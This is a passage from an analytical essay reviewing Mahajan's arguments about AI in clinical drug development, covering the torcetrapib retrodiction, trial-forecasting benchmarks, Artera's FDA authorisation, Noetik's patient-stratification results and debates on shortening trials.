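Mahajan is optimistic about two companies that sell AI for the clinical stage. Weave Bio automates regulatory filings, and Convoke gathers and organises information for drug companies. Neither claims to discover anything new about a drug. They lower Y by saving staff time, and their customers can easily check the work, whereas checking a claim that certain patients will be harmed may take another trial. He concludes that anyone who claims their tool raises T should sell it to preclinical teams, even if it concerns something that will only matter in the clinic. Axiom Bio's forecasts of liver injury fit this rule because chemists can still change the molecule in response to a preclinical warning.

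The rule depends on the advice being hard to verify. If a tool built up a long record of correct forecasts, a company would have reason to trust it at any stage.

Mahajan himself suggests that the obstacle may be cultural. Nobody in these meetings fully understands what the drug does in the body, so nobody gives much weight to theories about it, and AI might one day find patterns that people cannot. Companies once didn't trust outside contractors to design trials or electronic systems to record the data, and now they use both. They also already hire consultants to give them unwelcome advice about drugs in trials, which seems to me to closely resemble what he says they won't buy from an AI company.

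The essay calls interpreting trial results rote, but Mahajan notes in a footnote that one scientist who does this work told him it is complicated, involves a lot of internal discussion and relies heavily on the literature. If the scientist is right, there is more for AI to do than the essay suggests. Mahajan admits that his sources may know only one part of the industry.

A reader commenting on Owl Posting objected on different grounds, arguing that if executives decide as haphazardly as the story implies, AI only needs to match them at a lower cost. The reader added that executive pay is a substantial part of a typical biotechnology company's spending, but conceded that investors and staff may want experienced people in charge. Someone who appears to be Mahajan agreed with the objection but expected the change to take longer than people think for high-stakes decisions. By late 2025, Mahajan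 was arguing for using AI at the clinical stage to choose patients.

### Could AI have predicted torcetrapib?

The essay ends with an experiment meant to convince a sceptical drug company. Mahajan tried to predict the famous failure of torcetrapib, Pfizer's cholesterol drug. Torcetrapib raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking a protein called CETP, and Pfizer hoped it would prevent heart disease.

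The Phase 3 trial, ILLUMINATE, gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. Mahajan says mortality was 60% higher on torcetrapib. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 with the statin alone, which matches his figure, and the published analysis puts the increase at 58%. Torcetrapib raised the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, so a Phase 2 trial with a few hundred patients would have had almost no chance of detecting the increase from deaths alone.

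Mahajan gave the problem to Falcon, a literature-review tool from the research organisation FutureHouse. He told it to use only papers from before 2006, which he took to be the year the ILLUMINATE trial began, and to write as a scientist who did not know the result. Enrolment actually began in August 2004, but the cutoff still excluded the outcome because Pfizer did not stop the trial until December 2006.

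Falcon's output included a warning that CETP affects several kinds of fat in the blood and that blocking it might have unintended consequences, and a note that some people with mutations that lower HDL seem to have less heart disease. Mahajan calls this exciting because he reads it as a hint of off-target effects, which he blames for the failure. But the warning was about CETP, the intended target. The best-known off-target effect was on the adrenal glands, which made more aldosterone, a hormone that can raise blood pressure. According to Mahajan, the early trials had already shown small increases in blood pressure and adrenal hormones, but Falcon's output did not mention the hormones.

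Its doubts about the target may still have been sound. The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that off-target effects alone are unlikely to explain why CETP blockers disappointed. Another drug in that class, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure and still failed to reduce cardiovascular deaths.

Falcon's report also seems to draw on information about what later happened to the drug. It mentioned "early terminations of phase 3 studies", which no paper from before 2006 could have described. Mahajan noticed this and suspected that the model was drawing on its training data. Telling a model to ignore later information doesn't work well, because, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains, language models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. Restricting the search by date isn't enough either. *TEMPO* (2026) found that later information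 got through even strict date filters. Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, warn that titles and trial identifiers can trigger a model's memory, and Mahajan's prompt named both the drug and the trial.

Blood samples offer better evidence that Pfizer could have caught the problem sooner. In *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*, Williams, Murthy and colleagues (2018) measured proteins in samples that Pfizer had stored from 472 ILLUMINATE patients and applied an existing nine-protein score for cardiovascular risk. Within three months, predicted risk had risen about one percentage point more in patients on torcetrapib than in the others. Pfizer had followed patients for a median of 550 days when it stopped the trial. Angiopoietin-2, the protein with the most weight in the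 score, is one that the AI in Mahajan's abandoned draft proposed measuring.

The draft's idea was therefore less far-fetched than he came to think. However, Williams and colleagues knew the outcome when they did the work, and several of them worked for the company that makes the test. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, want to use such measurements in small early trials. They took the proteins that torcetrapib had changed and used inherited genetic differences to estimate which of them cause disease. Six affected blood pressure. Four of these pointed to the rise that the trial found and two pointed to a fall, so Pfizer would have had only a weak warning.

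### Forecasting trials that have not finished

A fairer test uses trials whose results appeared after the model's training. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a test from trials with no public results before a cutoff date. They enforced the cutoff by searching the web and medical databases for earlier mentions of each trial's results. A manual check of 50 trials found one doubtful case, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

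The table shows scores on two kinds of question: whether the treatment did significantly better than the comparison, and whether the trial met a given endpoint, which is a goal set in advance. The scores are balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. The random forest and the neural network are simpler models that Wang and colleagues trained on older trials.

| Forecaster | Better than comparison, results after January 2025 | Better than comparison, results after August 2025 | Met endpoint, results after January 2025 | Met endpoint, results after August 2025 |
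|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63.8% | 61.6% | 71.5% | 66.5% |
| Neural network | 57.9% | 67.6% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 77.6% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9% | 73.7% | 80.2% | 57.9% |

The language models did best at comparing treatments, but they fell behind the simpler models on the later endpoint questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that memorized results helped Opus 4.5 on the earlier set, because its training data ran to August 2025. But memorization probably explains little of its 22-point drop on endpoints, since GPT-5 dropped 19 points and they don't suspect that its training data included the results. They also found that showing a language model similar completed trials sometimes helped, while showing it animal and observational studies made its forecasts worse.

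These are 2025 models, and their successors are much stronger, but the scores are still relevant to Mahajan's argument. If the odds beforehand were even and a warning about his fictional drug were right 74% of the time, the company would be about 74% sure that the warning was correct. With the invented figures above, that is enough to justify excluding the subgroup but not enough to justify stopping.

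A forecast can also be useful without being very accurate, because companies often estimate T from an industry average. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) compared a model's estimates with Citeline's averages and found the model closer to the actual result in 71% of Phase 2 trials. The test trials came from the same data set as the training trials, so this was an easier test than forecasting new trials. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* reports a model that scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developers didn't separate the phases, and Phase 3 trials succeed about twice as often as Phase 2 trials, so a model can score well above chance from the phase alone.

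At least one company, Formation Bio, already buys drugs partly on the basis of such forecasts. The drugs it buys are in trials or about to enter them. *Introducing Delphi* describes the company's system of AI agents, which estimates whether a trial will meet its main goal and stores each dated forecast before the results come out. Delphi correctly predicted that abdakibart, an antibody for a painful skin disease, would succeed in a Phase 2 trial. The company doesn't report how accurate the forecasts have been overall.

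### AI in running and reviewing trials

Mahajan wrote in May 2025 that he couldn't think of a biotechnology start-up that was going against his argument. QuantHealth, founded in 2020, arguably was. It simulates trials so that companies can compare thousands of possible protocols. According to the trade site BiopharmaTrend, QuantHealth reported in 2025 that it had simulated more than 350 trials with up to about 90% accuracy and saved one of the ten largest drug companies about $31.4 million. These are the company's own figures, and "up to" leaves the typical accuracy unclear. QuantHealth and Formation Bio both give their advice before a customer or buyer commits to a trial or a purchase, when changing plans is still cheap. Their business suggests that Mahajan's deadline for useful advice falls at each such commitment, and that a drug in Phase 2 still has several ahead of it.

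Little research on language models deals with trials once they are under way. *Large Language Models Across the Clinical Trial Lifecycle* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies. Only 5.6% dealt with the conduct of the trial, compared with 40.8% on analysis, 31.0% on recruiting patients and 18.3% on design.

Mahajan also thought that the FDA's plans to use more AI could prove him wrong. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff an AI assistant, Elsa, for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects. These tasks are closer to the paperwork he had already exempted than to judging whether a drug works. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), an opinion piece from a Harvard law centre, discusses models that companies might use to support an application for approval. It recommends that companies test the models against real patients' outcomes, and show reviewers the training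 data and the ways the models fail. It also recommends that the FDA still require a randomised trial in people when only such a trial can settle a question.

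## Choosing patients and shortening trials: the argument since late 2025

In *Cancer has a surprising amount of detail*, published on Owl Posting in late 2025, Mahajan argues that doctors will need AI to work out which cancer drug suits which patient. Drug companies call this patient stratification, or grouping patients by their expected response to a drug. A company that does it well can test a drug only in patients who are likely to benefit.

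### From single markers to combinations

Doctors already choose some cancer drugs using a biomarker, a measurable feature of a patient or tissue that helps predict how the disease will progress or respond to treatment. Mahajan's main example is HER2, a protein that some breast tumours make in excess. In the 1980s Axel Ullrich at Genentech showed that HER2 makes cancers aggressive, and Dennis Slamon at UCLA found that patients whose tumours overproduced it did worse. Their work led to trastuzumab (Herceptin), an antibody that blocks HER2. It can save the life of a patient whose tumour is HER2-positive but does nothing for one whose tumour is HER2-negative. The two kinds of tumour can look alike under a microscope until a laboratory stains for the protein.

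Such markers fail to explain many patients' responses. Mahajan cites an estimate that 44% of American cancer patients were eligible for a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that stops tumours from switching off immune cells, but only about 12.5% benefited. Researchers have proposed many more markers, but he says almost none have become clinically useful. He accepts that poor validation is partly to blame, but thinks the field also expects too much of each marker. He argues that if the known markers explain, say, 60% of the differences between patients, no single new marker can explain the rest.

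That goes too far. The 60% is only an illustration, and one marker could account for much of the other 40%. He also quotes a paper's claim that hardly any new markers have entered the clinic since the early 1980s, but the paper is about markers in the blood. Tumour markers have entered the clinic since then. One of his own examples is Tagrisso, a drug for lung cancers with certain mutations, and researchers first linked such mutations to drug response in 2004. His weaker claim, that much of what remains lies in combinations of markers, may still be right.

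Twenty yes-or-no markers make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible groups of patients, too many for any trial to fill. A statistical model avoids this problem by assuming that most of the groups don't need separate study. If each marker raises or lowers the chance of response by a fixed amount, the model needs only twenty weights, and it can score a patient whose exact combination is absent from its data. Oncotype DX and MammaPrint, breast cancer tests from the early 2000s, combine the activity of many genes in roughly this way. Mahajan, however, compares markers to words and their combinations to grammar, which suggests that the meaning of one marker depends on the others. The stronger this dependence, the more patients are needed to fit a model, since twenty markers form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

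His best example of a combined score for choosing a drug is Myriad Genetics' myChoice test. Some tumours cannot properly repair breaks in their DNA, and drugs called PARP inhibitors often work well against them. Mutations in the BRCA genes can cause this weakness, as can faults in many other genes. The test combines three measures of chromosome damage into one score, with a cut-off that Myriad set from patient data. Mahajan reports that simpler methods would have missed 19% to 61% of the patients myChoice identifies.

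### What the FDA authorised

Mahajan gives more weight to the ArteraAI Prostate Test. As he describes it, a model uses a slide of a patient's biopsy and a few clinical variables to estimate the risk that the cancer will spread within ten years and, if that risk is high, to predict whether the patient would benefit from abiraterone, a drug that lowers testosterone. He says the FDA authorised the test almost entirely because the model could identify which patients in old Phase 3 trials had responded to hormone therapy.

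The FDA's authorisation, dated 31 July 2025, is narrower. It covers forecasts of the ten-year risk that prostate cancer will spread to distant parts of the body or kill the patient. It applies to men of 55 or older whose cancer has not spread, and it does not mention response to any drug. According to the FDA's summary of the decision, the slide image is the model's only input. Doctors can enter clinical data, but the software just prints them in its report.

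The mistake is easy to make because Artera sells a broader test under almost the same name. An Artera brochure lists predictions of benefit from short-term hormone therapy as well as "abiraterone insights". The company had presented its evidence on abiraterone at a cancer conference a few weeks before the FDA's order, and Urology Times (2025) covered both the drug and the authorisation in one article.

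A prognostic marker helps forecast how a disease will progress, while a predictive marker helps forecast whether a particular drug will change its course. A man may be at high risk and still gain nothing from abiraterone. Researchers can fairly easily use old samples to show that a marker is prognostic, because they need only the slides and a record of the patients' outcomes. To show that it is predictive, they must also compare treated and untreated patients with similar scores, preferably from a randomised trial.

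The model predicted the course of the disease well. Artera trained it largely on slides from randomised trials and validated it in 886 patients at three American sites. The ten-year risk of distant spread was 28.1% in the high-risk group and 3.3% in the low-risk group, compared with 8.1% overall. Only 72 of the patients were African American, and among those the model rated low-risk, the ten-year risk was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for other low-risk patients.

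Mahajan is therefore right that the FDA will accept a score whose reasoning no doctor can follow, but he is wrong to treat this decision as proof that such a score can match patients to drugs. A prognostic score can still help a trial. If a company enrolled only high-risk men, it would see the cancer spread about three and a half times as often and could test a preventive drug in far fewer people.

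### Cutting the failure rate from 95% to 70%

In his Asterisk interview, published after the cancer essay and no later than mid-March 2026, Mahajan presents Noetik's work on patient stratification as a way to improve drug testing rather than drug design. At today's 95% failure rate for cancer drugs, a company must test an average of 20 drugs for each approval (1 ÷ 0.05). At his target failure rate of 70%, it would need to test about 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.30).

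Costs would fall by less than this. Suppose early trials cost $50 million per drug, a Phase 3 trial costs $200 million, and half the drugs in Phase 3 succeed. For each approval, a company now spends $1 billion on early trials of 20 drugs and $400 million on two Phase 3 trials. If better selection improves only the early phases, their cost falls to $167 million, but the $400 million for Phase 3 stays the same. The total cost per approval then falls by 60%, even though the company tests 83% fewer drugs.

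Reaching the goal also requires that many failed drugs work in some patients. Of every 100 cancer drugs, about 25 that now fail would have to succeed. Each would need to help an identifiable group of patients enough to outweigh its harms, and the group would have to be large enough to fill a trial and repay the cost. Stratifying patients can't make a drug work if its biological target has nothing to do with the disease.

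Mahajan says that after a cancer drug fails, researchers often publish a paper on the few patients who responded. He says the explanations are complicated and rarely useful, but he sees them as the beginnings of a system that could predict who will respond. Some of these explanations will rest on coincidence, because a researcher who tests 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance threshold will find about five that seem to matter.

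The data needed to tell real patterns from coincidences are hard to get. Companies running trials often measure one or two markers in a tumour sample, then throw the sample away or store it where outsiders can't easily get it. Mahajan thinks much of Artera's advantage lay in persuading several reluctant companies to share. He also conceded that the case for AI at the clinical stage is so far mostly a promise: "It is not obviously true that any of it has borne fruit yet."

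### Noetik's first results

Some evidence has since come from Noetik, his employer. In June 2025 Noetik and Agenus announced a search for markers that would identify patients who respond to botensilimab and balstilimab, two antibodies that Agenus gives together to help the immune system attack tumours. About one in five patients in Agenus's trials responded, and the usual markers could not identify them.

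Agenus (2026) announced the first results in May 2026. Noetik's model, TARIO-2, uses a routine pre-treatment slide to estimate the activity of nearly 19,000 genes across the tumour. Noetik had trained TARIO-2 on other patients' tumours, and then used its estimates to train a second model on the outcomes of Agenus's Phase 1b trial. The largest group of patients had a type of metastatic colorectal cancer that usually resists immunotherapy, and had no active tumours in the liver. Buntz (2026), in *Noetik's TARIO-2*, reports that among these 49 patients, 64% of the top-scoring 30% responded, against 9% of the rest.

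These percentages fit 9 responders out of 14 and 3 out of 35. The 95% confidence intervals are about 39% to 84% and 3% to 22%, so the gap is probably not due to chance alone. Noetik scored each patient with a model trained on the other patients, which guards against simple memorisation. But all the patients came from one trial, and the results for ovarian cancer and sarcoma were only "supportive trends". Noetik's chief executive, Ron Alfa, says the company still needs to test the model in a prospective trial.

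The high scorers also lived longer. In an analysis of 47 patients, more than half of the top group were still alive when the analysis ended, while median survival in the rest was 13.3 months. Everyone received the drugs, though, so some of the high scorers might have lived longer anyway. The result on response is harder to explain this way, because advanced colorectal tumours seldom shrink without treatment. Agenus's combination is now in a Phase 3 trial called BATTMAN. If Noetik froze its model and then scored slides from both arms of that trial, it could find out how far the model predicts the drugs' effect rather than just the course of the disease.

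A researcher commenting on Owl Posting raised a different concern about an earlier Noetik model, OCTO-VC, which can simulate the effect of making a gene more or less active. The commenter had evaluated similar models and listed eight independent studies in which such models performed poorly, often worse than a guess based on the average of the training data. This is a serious problem for Noetik's hope of discovering new targets by simulation. It matters less for the Agenus result, because TARIO-2 ranked the tumours without simulating any changes to them.

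Drug companies are interested anyway. In January 2026 GSK committed $50 million in upfront and near-term payments to license Noetik's models for lung and colorectal cancer, according to Fierce Biotech's *GSK inks a model deal in $50M bet on Noetik's cancer AI* (2026). Noetik has since earned the first milestone payment by delivering working software.

### The change since May 2025

In a May 2025 essay on Owl Posting, Mahajan advised selling tools like Noetik's only to preclinical teams. About six weeks later, he announced his new job at the company in *Joining Noetik*, though Noetik works mostly on drugs in Phases 1 to 3.

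The two positions are closer than they look. In Mahajan's fictional case, the AI reinterpreted a finished trial when the executives had almost made their decision. Noetik wants to advise a company before its next trial, while it can still choose the patients cheaply. Even so, Mahajan's rule that response should be predicted almost entirely in the preclinical stage needs changing. Noetik could train its response model only on data from patients who had already taken Agenus's drugs, which no preclinical team could have had.

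His objection that a narrower group shrinks the market also still applies. If Agenus had treated only the 14 top scorers, it would have kept nine of the 12 responders but lost 71% of its patients. Whether selection pays depends on the drug's chance of success without it. Suppose a drug would earn $3 billion if sold to everyone, after trials costing $300 million, or $900 million if sold to a selected 30%, after trials costing $150 million. If selection raises the chance of success from 10% to 40%, the drug's expected value rises from zero to $210 million. If it raises the chance from 50% to 80%, the expected value falls from $1.2 billion to $570 million.

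Companies therefore have good reason to select patients if a drug would otherwise probably fail, and to avoid selecting them if it would probably pass anyway. Selection may not reduce sales in proportion to the number of patients excluded, since a company can often charge more for a drug that works in most of the people who take it. Trastuzumab became one of the most successful cancer drugs ever, although it is used in breast cancer only for HER2-positive tumors, and most breast cancers are HER2-negative.

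### Could a trial take one year?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed clinical trials with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug does not work, Amodei suggested that as AI designed better drugs, trials would become much faster and might take a year. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Researchers testing even a very good drug must still recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for results.

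Success and speed are more closely connected than Teslo allows, because a trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients. For a standard trial with two equal groups, the number needed in each is about 16 × (σ/δ)², where δ is the drug's average effect and σ is the spread of outcomes between patients (their standard deviation). Doubling the effect therefore cuts the number of patients to a quarter, but it doesn't change how long each patient's outcome takes to appear. The table assumes a company recruits ten patients a month and follows each for two years.

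| Drug's effect | Patients needed | Recruitment | Follow-up after the last patient joins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a standard deviation | 512 | 51 months | 24 months | 75 months |
| Half a standard deviation | 128 | 13 months | 24 months | 37 months |

The better drug halves the length of the trial, but no drug could bring it below two years. Amodei's figure is realistic where outcomes appear quickly, as in the psoriasis trial that compared zasocitinib with its rival after 16 weeks. Safety also sets a minimum number of patients. To rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm that affects one patient in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people without seeing a case.

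Choosing patients has the same effect on a trial as improving the drug. If a drug helps only 30% of patients, its average effect in a mixed group is 30% of its effect in those it helps. A trial that enrolled only those patients would need 9% (0.3²) as many people. The company would screen more than three people for each one it enrolled, but the total screened would still be only about 30% of the original trial's enrollment. Mahajan can therefore agree with Amodei that AI could make trials faster, though he expects more from choosing patients than from designing molecules.

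Teslo's strongest example is osteoporosis. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. Results in these rats predict human results so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, against an average of about 58%. Yet the high success rate has not been enough to attract investment, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a Phase 3 trial usually follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

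A surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, can shorten a trial. Mahajan hopes that AI will find such signals for Alzheimer's disease in data from a patient's first few months in a trial. Teslo agrees that AI could help but doubts that science is the main obstacle. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials, a delay she blames on data scattered among companies, weak incentives to pay for work that would benefit everyone, and a slow regulatory process.

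Mahajan also mentions Unlearn.AI, which uses records from past trials to simulate the control group, the patients who do not receive the new drug. This could speed up recruitment, but past patients may differ from current ones in ways the records don't show. A safer method is to keep a real control group and use AI to forecast how each patient would do without the drug, so that differences between patients obscure less of the drug's effect. If the forecasts correlate at 0.5 with actual outcomes, the trial needs about a quarter (0.5²) fewer patients.

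Regulators can save time and money without any AI. The FDA bases its approval decisions on large trials called pivotal trials. It traditionally asked for two, but in 2026 it made one, backed by other evidence, the default requirement. For an osteoporosis drug, dropping the second trial could save hundreds of millions of dollars. It would save less time, because companies often run both at once, and it would change little for many cancer drugs, which the FDA already approved on a single trial. The risk is that the FDA will approve more drugs that don't work. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, such a drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two, so the quality of the other evidence matters a lot.

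### Trials as a source of ideas

Jack Scannell, who has long been sceptical of AI drug companies, observed in 2012 that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug had doubled about every nine years since 1950. He and Teslo argue that the way to reverse this is to make trials cheaper and learn more from them. Some critics answered that this treats biotechnology like a casino, and that companies should bring better drugs to trials instead of testing more of them.

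Teslo, in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, replies that early trials often improve drugs. Her example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, engineer them to attack cancer and return them to the body. The first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory but had little lasting effect in patients. In small trials, usually of fewer than ten people, researchers tracked the cells and found that they reached the blood and recognised the cancer but soon dwindled. They then added a second activation signal, and in a 2011 study the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold. In a later trial in children and young adults with a severe leukaemia, 82% went into complete remission.

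To get more such trials, Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In interviews she describes as informal, people in the industry told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast.

In *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, published in The Century of Biology, an early-stage biotechnology investor defends preclinical research. He agrees that trials are the main reason for rising costs, and cites a government estimate that preclinical work is only 7% of spending on a drug. But small companies often sell their drugs to larger ones before Phase 3, and preclinical work is about 30% of spending up to the end of Phase 2. He adds that drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed. He invests in discovery for a living, but the genetic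 evidence is a good reason to doubt Mahajan's remark that the field doesn't need better preclinical research.

Mahajan told Asterisk that his aims and Scannell's "feel closely aligned". He and Teslo agree that testing in people is the bottleneck and that AI needs more human data, but they differ on which part of the problem to fix. Teslo told Patrick McKenzie, in *We should stop burning pharma trials' lab notes, with Ruxandra Teslo*, that every biotechnology company already exists to raise success rates, and that she works instead on the cost and length of each trial. The savings from the two approaches would multiply, since halving both the cost of a trial and the number of trials per approval would cut the total cost per approval to a quarter. Cheaper early trials would also give companies like Noetik more patients to learn from, provided whoever runs them keeps the tumour samples.
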